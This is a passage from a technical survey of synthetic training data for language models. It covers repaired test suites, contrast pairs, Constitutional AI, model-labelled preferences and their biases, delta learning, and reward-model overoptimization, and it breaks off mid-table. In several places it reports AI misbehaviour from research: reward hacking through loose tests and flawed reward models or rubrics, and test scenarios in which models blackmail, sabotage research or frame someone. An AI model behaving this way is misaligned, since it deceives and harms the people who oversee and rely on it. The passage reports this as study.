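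A strengthened suite could meet these conditions and still accept the wrong patch that revealed the old suite's weakness. Liu and colleagues later added a check that requires a wrong patch to get full reward under the old tests and zero under the new ones. They ran it on only 20 tasks, after building the suites used for training, so it is unclear how many of the 4,909 suites reject the wrong patches that the old ones accepted.

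### Does repairing the tests improve the student?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in two controlled comparisons and measured the results on 483 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the first comparison, one student trained on the 7,500 tasks that the agent had reviewed and accepted. The other trained on 7,500 tasks from the same three datasets, in the same proportions, that had passed only the fail-to-pass check. The agent had rejected most of these, but R2E-Gym had too few rejected tasks, so 657 came from the accepted set with their original issues.

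The student trained on the reviewed tasks scored higher at all five checkpoints. By step 250 it had solved 35.3% of its tasks in all eight attempts of a group, compared with 23.8% for the other student. The review removed some tasks with restrictive tests or bad reference fixes as well as those with loose tests, so this comparison shows the value of the whole review.

The second comparison isolates the effect of the tests by training both students on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original suites and the other with the strengthened ones. The student with the strengthened tests scored higher at every matched checkpoint. It reached 59.1% at step 200, while the other student's best score through step 350 was 55.5%. On the training tasks, however, the student with the original tests scored higher. By step 250, all eight attempts in a group had passed on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0%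 for the student with the strengthened tests. This is most likely because the original tests accepted some incorrect patches. The difference isn't an exact count of these false successes, because the two students learned from different rewards and so wrote different patches.

This is stronger evidence against loose tests than the mixed results from MBPP and *AceReason-Nemotron*, because only the tests changed. But most of the comparisons used one training run per condition, and Liu and colleagues put the normal variation between runs at about 2 points.

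The benefit of the reviewed tasks is less clear in the longer runs. A student trained on all 7,500 reviewed tasks scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.0% for one trained on unfiltered R2E-Gym tasks. On one version of SWE-Bench Pro both students scored 38.3%, and on another the student trained on reviewed tasks scored 59.7%, compared with 60.5% for the other. The two runs also used different settings and task sources, so they are a poor test of the review. They suggest, though, that the gain on SWE-bench Verified, which the researchers also used to choose checkpoints, may not carry over fully to other benchmarks.

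### Small edits that change the label

Wrong answers used as training data are most informative when they differ from a right answer in only one important way. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton tried this with text classifiers in 2020, asking crowd workers to edit film reviews just enough to make positive reviews negative or negative reviews positive. Training on the original and edited reviews together is called counterfactual data augmentation. A classifier trained only on the originals might learn that the word "horror" predicts a bad review. If the edited reviews are still about horror films but have the opposite labels, the word no longer predicts the label.

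Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in the same year as a way to test models. Experts slightly edit existing test items, usually so that the correct label changes, and check whether a model's prediction changes too. Performance fell by up to 25% on some of these sets. In both projects, people wrote the edits and decided the new labels, which is slow. Joshi and He found in 2022 that a model trained on counterfactual edits can neglect useful features that the editors happened not to change.

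For code, a program can do most of the checking. The rejected interval function in the original preference pair is a mutant of the chosen one, and the test with [1, 10] and [2, 3] proves it wrong. Any mutant that fails a valid test can become the rejected half of a pair.

### Breaking one criterion

Open-ended answers can't be checked with unit tests, but they may have a rubric. The rubric for the museum curator's request, which asks for five obscure artifacts, each from a different culture and period, has ten criteria. A model could write an answer that meets all ten, then a second version that is still right except that two artifacts come from the same culture.

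*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built 28,683 pairs this way for prompts in medicine, law and finance, instruction following, and creative writing. Gemini 3 Pro wrote an answer, GPT-4.1 checked it against every criterion, and Gemini revised it until it met them all. Gemini then wrote a worse answer of about the same length that broke only the chosen criteria. GPT-4.1 checked that this answer broke those criteria and met all the others, and sent it back to Gemini with an explanation if it failed either check. The worse answer breaks one criterion in the hardest pairs and three or five in the easiest, depending on the type of prompt.

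The second check matters because one change can easily break several criteria. For example, replacing an artifact with a more famous one from another culture might violate both "obscure" and "different cultures". A model trained on that pair could learn either distinction. If the new answer were also much shorter, the model could learn neither and pick up on the difference in length instead.

Li and colleagues reviewed 100 random items by hand and agreed with the pipeline's labels on 92%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 96%, and they don't report a separate rate for the hardest pairs. They built the pairs to evaluate base models, not to train them. A base model's tendency to give the better answer a higher probability correlated strongly with its post-trained version's scores (0.91 on the instruction-following prompts). This suggests that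 the pairs measure something relevant to post-training, but the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on them would learn the intended distinctions.

### Answering an altered prompt

A model asked for a bad answer often gives one that is too obviously bad. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by changing the prompt. A model answers the original prompt, then writes a similar prompt with a different meaning and gives a good answer to that one. This second answer serves as the bad answer to the original prompt. For the interval task, the altered prompt might ask for the parts that every interval shares. A correct function for that request is well written and sensible, but wrong for the original task.

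Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train an LLM judge, which reads the prompt and both answers and explains which is better. They started from 20,582 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and labelled the answer to the original prompt as the better one. For each pair, they sampled 15 judgements and kept one that agreed with this label, or discarded the pair if none did. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgements and repeated the process, using the new judge to produce the next round of judgements.

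Nobody checked directly that the second answer was worse, and the filter is weak. If a judge agrees with the intended label with probability $q$ on each independent attempt, the chance that the pair survives is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1-(1-q)^{15}$$

At $q = 0.2$, this is 96%, so a pair usually survives even when the judge disagrees with its label four times out of five. The filter mainly removes pairs on which the judge almost never agrees with the label. If the answer to the altered prompt happens to be better, the pair may well stay in the dataset with the wrong label.

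The method still raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels, from 75.4% to 88.3% after five rounds. The same procedure with human-labelled preferences reached 87.0%. In a separate comparison, training on answers to altered prompts gave 83.8% accuracy, compared with 80.7% when the model was asked to write bad answers.

### When artificial errors teach the wrong cue

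A model trained on deliberate errors can learn to recognize how the errors were made instead of what makes an answer wrong. Suppose every rejected interval-merging function comes from replacing `max(merged[-1][1], end)` with `end`. A judge can then label all the pairs correctly by looking for the word `max`. It would reject a correct function that uses an `if` statement instead, and accept an incorrect one that calls `max` in the wrong place. Length, tone and formatting can become cues in the same way. If the rejected answers come from a weaker model, the judge may learn to recognize that model's style.

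The altered-prompt method avoids one form of this problem. Both answers are written to be good, so a judge usually has to read the prompt to tell which one is wrong. A deliberately bad answer may have flaws that a judge can see without reading the prompt. This could explain the 3-point difference between the two methods, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

However, the method mostly teaches the judge to notice when an answer responds to a different request. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but some of its pairs were built with the same technique. Accuracy on the reasoning category rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, even though the training prompts were selected for reasoning. On MT-Bench, where people had compared ordinary model answers, agreement with the human choices rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.

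The type of error also mattered when Wang and colleagues trained judges for one round on pairs from different sources. Training with answers to altered prompts brought accuracy to 70.6% on Chat Hard and 81.6% on reasoning. Training with right and wrong solutions to school maths problems brought reasoning accuracy to 83.0%, the highest of the four sources they tried, but left Chat Hard at 58.8%, about where it had started. Pairs from a safety dataset gave the highest safety score.

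A developer can look for surface cues by training a small classifier to pick the rejected answer without seeing the prompt. If it does much better than chance, the answers contain cues that have nothing to do with the request. This test can miss cues that depend on the prompt, so the developer also needs to test the trained judge or student on mistakes that models made without being asked to.

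## Labelling preferences with a language model

When a developer builds a preference pair by putting a deliberate error in one answer, the developer already knows which answer is better. Most pairs instead contain two ordinary answers that a model wrote to the same prompt, and someone has to read both and choose. Tests can sometimes decide between two programs, but not between two summaries or pieces of advice. Since 2022, language models have increasingly made these choices in place of people.

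### Critique and revision

Lambert describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in preference training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution, and a few worked examples.

The first stage makes SFT data. It starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, and which therefore complies with many harmful requests. The assistant answers a harmful prompt, is told to identify what is harmful in its answer, and is then told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. Its critique says that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and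 might be illegal, and its revised answer advises against the idea for those reasons.

The pipeline revises each answer four times, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. It then pairs every revised answer with the original prompt and leaves out the critiques. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts and a model wrote another 140,335, so four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 answers. To keep the student helpful, Bai and colleagues added two ordinary answers for each of 135,296 prompts from a separate helpfulness set. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the whole collection.

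The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Reward models trained on human labels scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful after each further revision. Large models' revisions were about as harmless without critiques as with them, and the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated even when the revision improved the answer. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step because it may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

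### Choosing between two answers under a principle

The second stage makes preference pairs. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then reads the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). One of the principles is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities the feedback model assigns to (A) and (B) become the label.

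This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these and on 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer, then used the reward model for RL.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels of harm. But the comparison somewhat favoured the resulting model, because the workers who supplied the labels had tended to reward evasive answers, while those who compared the finished models had instructions to prefer answers in which the model explained its objections.

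With too much RL, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage such responses seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues judged this only by reading the outputs.

### How Anthropic uses a constitution in 2026

The 16 principles were a makeshift list for a research project. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a document of more than 80 pages for its Claude models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly explain the reasons for the behaviour they want and keep strict rules for a few cases with very high stakes. They worry that a model trained to follow a narrow rule can learn a broader lesson from it. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the user, might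 learn to put protecting itself first.

When Anthropic released Claude's constitution, it stated that Claude uses the document to make many kinds of synthetic training data, including material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Anthropic can use all of these to train later Claude models. In the announcement, Anthropic did not explain how Claude produces the rankings or what share of the preference data they make up.

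Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give more detail on Anthropic's current form of critique and revision in *Teaching Claude Why*. They made a dataset in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts and improves each prompt, writes an answer, then rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of cases. The rate was 19% when the answers weren't rewritten and 2% when the prompts weren't improved.

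In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues generated training conversations similar to the test scenarios and used an LLM judge to keep those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When they also gave the generating model extra instructions about how to respond, and removed them before training, the rate fell to about 3%. At least on Anthropic's own tests, getting the model to write better answers helped much more than selecting from its usual ones.

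### From a comparison to a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the labelling step in detail. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF replaces the human feedback with a model's.) Their judge reads instructions, a text and two candidates, and the prompt ends just before the verdict. The pipeline reads the probabilities of the two possible verdict tokens and rescales them to add up to one:

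$$q = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B", and $q$ is the judge's probability that the answer shown as A is better. The pipeline then gives the judge the same pair in the opposite order and averages the two results.

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts. Answer 1 is 200 words longer than answer 2.

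| Order | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Rescaled probability for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 shown as A | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Answer 1 shown as B | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The average is 0.60, a weak preference for answer 1. The judge chose answer 1 in one order and answer 2 in the other, so a pipeline that records only the verdicts would treat the pair as a tie and drop it.

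A reward model can learn from the 0.60 directly. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards it gives the two answers, and $q$ is now the averaged label for answer 1, its loss on the pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(r_1-r_2)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

The loss is lowest when $r_1-r_2=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is 0.41 for $q=0.6$. With a hard label, where $q=1$, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training pushes the two rewards apart even when the pair is nearly tied. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard labels.

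Lee and colleagues also had the judge explain its view of both candidates before giving a verdict, and this consistently brought its labels closer to human ones. Longer instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks. However, a judge that explains first usually names a winner in its explanation, so the probability it then assigns to each candidate is close to 0 or 1, even if the same judge would have picked the other answer after a different explanation.

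One remedy is to sample several explanations and average the resulting probabilities. In Bai and colleagues' tests, averaging five slightly improved accuracy. For training they used a method that took less compute. They raised every probability below 40% to 40% and lowered every one above 60% to 60%. By the formula above, the target reward difference for any pair is then at most 0.41. Without this limit, RL produced more extreme answers.

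### Model labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared labels from people with labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model. They trained one reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with RL, and asked people to compare the results.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on model labels, preferred over the SFT model | 71% | 63% |
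| Trained on human labels, preferred over the SFT model | 73% | 64% |
| Trained on model labels, preferred over trained on human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between the two kinds of label was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately and considered 88% harmless after training on model labels, compared with 76% for human labels and 64% for the SFT model. Combining both kinds of label did no better than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

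The experiment was good evidence that a model could replace crowdworkers in labelling short summaries and chat. It doesn't show the same for harder subjects, where a judge may be unable to tell which answer is correct. The human labels also came from older public datasets, so the experiment didn't test how good a developer's labels could be if they came from carefully chosen experts.

UltraFeedback, also from 2023, made this kind of labelling common in open research. GPT-4 rated answers from various other models, and developers turned the ratings into pairs for DPO. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wide use of DPO. Tülu 3, from 2024, follows a similar recipe with newer models. According to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), Tülu 3's developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts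 from several strong models and had GPT-4o score them. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen one and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. The scoring cost about 10,000 dollars, or roughly 4 cents per prompt.

Model judges still often disagree with people. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but the two figures come from different data, so the gap is weak evidence of how much worse the model is.

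More recent work mostly combines human and model feedback. According to Lambert, Nvidia has used human preferences from the data company Scale AI and model feedback for several of its Nemotron models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a 2026 method that combines many biased model labels with a few good human ones, and gives conditions under which the result recovers human preferences.

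### Position, length and self-preference

A judge can favour an answer because of where it appears, how long it is or who wrote it. A simple model of the judge's verdict puts the three biases side by side:

$$\log\frac{q_1}{1-q_1} = s + bP + cL + dO$$

Here $q_1$ is the judge's probability that answer 1 is better, and $s$ is the part of its verdict that depends on quality. $P$ is 1 if answer 1 comes first and −1 if it comes second. $L$ is how much longer answer 1 is, in hundreds of words. $O$ is 1 if the judge wrote answer 1, −1 if it wrote answer 2, and 0 if it wrote both or neither. The numbers $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the strengths of the biases.

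**Position.** The standard test for position bias is to swap the answers and see whether the verdict changes. Lee and colleagues found this bias in their judges, especially the smaller ones. In the museum example, the left side of the equation is 1.10 when answer 1 comes first and −0.20 when it comes second. Swapping the answers changes only the sign of $P$, so $b$ is half the difference between these values, or 0.65. Without the position term, the left side is half their sum, or 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 0.61.

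A pipeline that drops every pair with conflicting verdicts loses the closest pairs. With this judge, the verdict flips whenever everything except position adds up to between −0.65 and 0.65, which corresponds to a probability between 34% and 66%. The pipeline drops more pairs if the judge has a stronger position bias. The dropped pairs can be the ones with the finest distinctions, but they are also the ones the judge is most likely to get wrong.

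Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove length bias, because answer 1 is longer in either position. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 for every extra hundred words. Answer 1's 200 extra words then contribute 0.6 to the score difference. Since the total difference is only 0.45, quality contributes −0.15, so answer 2 is slightly better and the label is wrong even though the judge saw both orders.

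To measure this bias, a developer can pad an answer without adding content and count how often the verdict changes. Checking how often the judge picks the longer answer is less informative, since longer answers are often more complete. The developer can correct for the bias by comparing only answers of similar length, or by estimating $c$ from many pairs and recomputing the label with $L$ set to zero. If the estimate of $c$ is too high, the second method will penalize useful detail.

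People may also favour long answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, RL made the answers longer with either kind of label, which could have influenced the human evaluators. Both trained models still beat the SFT model after a correction for length, but on a third dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither showed a meaningful improvement after the correction.

**Self-preference**, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers highly, is harder to measure because those answers may really be better. The usual test compares how often the judge prefers its own answers with how often people prefer them on the same pairs. One remedy is to use a judge from another developer. Another is to take both answers from the same model, as Constitutional AI does, so that $O$ is zero, though the judge may still favour whichever answer is closer to its own style.

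Developers have also released models trained specifically as judges, such as Prometheus and Auto-J, but Lambert finds that few documented training recipes use them. He considers a custom judge unnecessary for most developers, because AI companies already train their leading models extensively for judging, but he makes an exception for tasks that depend on a lot of private information. Repeated judgements or a tournament among several answers can make the labels more reliable, but neither method reduces their bias.

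### When one model answers and judges

In self-rewarding training, a name that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the student is also the judge:

```
repeat:
    the model writes several answers to each prompt
    the same model judges them
    the best and worst answers form a preference pair
    train the model on the pairs with DPO
```

Here the model itself has to tell its good answers from its bad ones. That can work when recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. Suppose the model writes a correct answer with probability $p$ and, given one correct and one wrong answer, picks the correct one with probability $q$. For pairs of two random answers, the chosen ones are correct more often than the rejected ones by

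$$2p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, 60% of the chosen answers and 40% of the rejected ones are correct, so a judge only somewhat better than chance can provide a useful signal. At $q = 0.5$ the signal disappears, and below that the labels favour incorrect answers. This is likely when the model misunderstands a prompt, because it will probably make the same mistake when it judges.

Lee and colleagues tested a simpler version in which the judge stays fixed. For helpful dialogue, they used the same PaLM 2 XS checkpoint as the starting model and the judge. The judge scored answers directly during RL, without a separate reward model. People preferred the trained model to the starting one in 66% of comparisons, so the model's judgements contained information that its answers did not yet reflect.

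In the full loop, the judge also changes. The next round has better labels if DPO improves the model's judgement along with its answers. But a judge that favours long answers trains the model to write longer ones, and no outside check corrects this bias before the next round.

### Pairs that need no judge

Delta learning labels preferences without a judge. A larger model and a smaller one answer the same prompt, and the pipeline always marks the larger model's answer as chosen. "Delta" refers to the difference in quality between the two answers.

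Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained Llama models on the rest. SFT on the chosen answer in each pair lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as expected from imitating weaker models. Surprisingly, DPO on the same pairs instead raised it to 64.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it to 59.0.

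They then isolated the effect using bold headings, which a program can count. The starting model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Average number of bold headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pushed the model towards using three headings per answer. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it kept adding them until nearly every word was a heading, even though no answer in the data had more than three.

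In a more realistic test, they trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 on pairs from much smaller models. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
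| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several models | 63.0 |

The best set of small-model pairs worked as well as the original data, and generating the answers took about 6% of the compute. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of these pairs. Training with GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9, so using it as a judge did not improve the result.

The chosen answers in the best set come from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is weak on average but scores 63.1 on the maths benchmark MATH, twice the student's initial 31.2. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning from a model that is better at maths. The result with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is harder to explain this way, because that model scores 66.2 on GSM8K, well below the student's initial 76.0. Training on its answers as the chosen ones still raised the student's score to 79.8.

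Olmo 3's developers also used pairs of this kind. DPO on the pairs improved their model, while SFT on the chosen answers made it worse.

Geng and colleagues next tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. A larger quality gap within a pair generally produced a better student, but the gains levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than it was before training. In those runs, DPO lowered the probability of both answers. The rejected answers were much better than anything the student usually wrote, so they suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour.

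Labelling the larger model's answer as the preferred one avoids a judge's biases, but the student can still learn surface cues from the larger model's answers. The experiment with headings shows how strongly such a cue can affect a student.

### Why a contrast can teach what imitation cannot

SFT has a fixed target. Its loss is lowest when the student writes as the teacher does, so training on a weaker teacher for long enough makes the student weaker. A preference pair supplies a direction instead. Leaving aside a positive weight, a DPO step on one pair moves the student's parameters along

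$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Whatever the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ have in common largely cancels, as the shared lines of the two interval functions did. Two small models from one family probably make many of the same mistakes, which SFT would teach but training on the contrast mostly would not.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that labels an input by which side of a plane it lies on. Each classifier is an arrow $\theta$ perpendicular to its plane, and $\theta^*$ is the perfect one. With inputs spread evenly in all directions, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and $\theta^*$:

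$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{\text{angle}}{180^\circ}$$

Let the student $\theta_0$ be 80% accurate, the better teacher $\theta_c$ 70% and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ 60%, with all arrows of length one. Imitating the better teacher would eventually bring the student down to 70%. Training it to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's moves it, on average, along the line

$$\theta_0+\lambda(\theta_c-\theta_r)$$

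where $\lambda$ grows with the amount of training. The better teacher's arrow extends 0.59 in the direction of $\theta^*$ and the worse teacher's only 0.31. Their difference therefore points towards the right answer by 0.28, even though both teachers are worse than the student. It also contains the teachers' errors, which do harm if they reinforce the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost always close to perpendicular, so this rarely happens. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve this student.

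The proof explains the direction of the effect better than its size. The best point on the line has an accuracy of only about 80.2% if the errors of all three classifiers are unrelated, but about 87% if the two teachers' errors point the same way, because most of the error then cancels. This may be one reason pairing models from the same family works well, although Geng and colleagues did not compare such pairs with pairs from different families.

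Training can also move the student past the best point on the line. In the case with unrelated errors, a student that trains for too long ends up at about 57%, below both of its teachers. DPO limits this drift by comparing the student with a frozen reference model, but this did not stop it in the experiment with headings.

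## Scoring answers with reward models and rubrics

A preference label only ranks two answers. To filter a dataset or run RL, a developer needs a score for each answer, including answers that were never compared with others. A reward model is trained on many preference pairs to produce this score. With a rubric, an LLM judge checks the answer against a list of criteria, and the results are combined into a score.

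### Training a reward model

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. For pairs with hard labels, the training loss from the previous section simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. If the model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, the loss is 0.47. With the scores the other way round it is 0.97, and training pushes them towards the right order. The finished model scores a new answer in one pass without writing any text, so it is cheap enough to run on millions of answers.

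Suppose a student model writes 16 answers to one prompt. A developer can use the scores in three ways:

- keep every answer that scores above a threshold
- keep only the highest-scoring answer (best-of-n, here with n = 16)
- make a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers

The threshold is the hardest of these to set, because scores for different prompts are not directly comparable. Subtracting the average score of a prompt's 16 answers gives every prompt the same zero point. However, the filter then judges each answer relative to the other 15, so it will usually keep at least one even when all 16 are bad.

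### How far best-of-n moves the answers

Rank all the answers the student could write by their score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given answer. For one random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

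With $n=16$ this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). It is 5.9 nats for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n=60{,}000$, so each further increase in divergence takes far more sampling. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model, so best-of-16 shifts the distribution of answers by the same amount whether the scores are excellent or random.

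### Why hard selection on a flawed score backfires

Suppose the quality of the student's answers and the reward model's errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is their sum. The best-scoring of 16 answers then scores 2.5 points above average, but only 1.25 of those points are quality. The rest is error, because selecting the highest score favours answers that the reward model overrates. With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score is 4.6 points above average and its quality is 2.3 points above. With errors of this kind, only half of the gain in score is a gain in quality, but choosing from more candidates still produces better answers.

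Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 has a feature that the reward model overrates by 10 points, such as invented catalogue numbers in the answer to the museum curator. The chance that at least one candidate has it is 1.6% with 16 candidates, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Such an answer will nearly always get the highest score, so choosing from more candidates eventually fills the dataset with this one mistake. RL can make the mistake common even with small groups, because each high reward for such an answer makes the student more likely to write another. In a preference pair, the answer with the mistake becomes the chosen one.

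### Measuring over-optimization

Measuring this decline with human raters would take many new labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimized answers for the proxy score and scored the results with the gold model.

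The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the early gain and how quickly it wears off, and their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$.

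Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. RL moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a developer can infer little about a safe divergence for one method from the other. A KL penalty, the usual defence against over-optimization, did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

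Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for RL also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's comparisons. Correcting for length did not prevent quality from declining.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model of the problem, the most that any method can gain is

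$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of answer quality, $K$ the divergence in nats, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so beyond a certain divergence only more data can help. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, that point is at 6.4 nats, about as far as best-of-1,600. A real reward model will probably reach its limit earlier, because the formula allows for perfect use of the data.

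Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached at any $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases by only 40% over this 500-fold range of data. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They selected and reweighted existing answers without training a student on them, so they haven't tested the rule in RL.

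### Writing a rubric and adding up the points

A rubric lists the reasons for a score, which a reward model does not give. Usually a model writes a separate rubric for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, the models received a reference answer and had to write 7 to 20 criteria that a grader could check without outside knowledge. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake), and gave it a weight.

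One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 to avoid overcorrecting. The rubric awards 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, and 12 for other criteria, and it subtracts 1 for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection. An answer that recommends all 780 units at once could still earn 10 points for using the formula and the patient's data and interpreting a blood value, then lose 1 for omitting the risk, which leaves 9 of 22 points, or 41%.

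During RL, a judge decides which criteria each answer meets. If $s_i$ is 1 when criterion $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight, one common formula for the reward is

$$R_1=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}$$

with results below 0 raised to 0. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use another, which gives points for avoiding each fault:

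$$R_2=\frac{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i s_i+\sum_{i:\,w_i<0}|w_i|(1-s_i)}{\sum_i|w_i|}$$

The table applies both to four answers to the museum curator's request, with three ordinary criteria and one penalty.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Empty answer |
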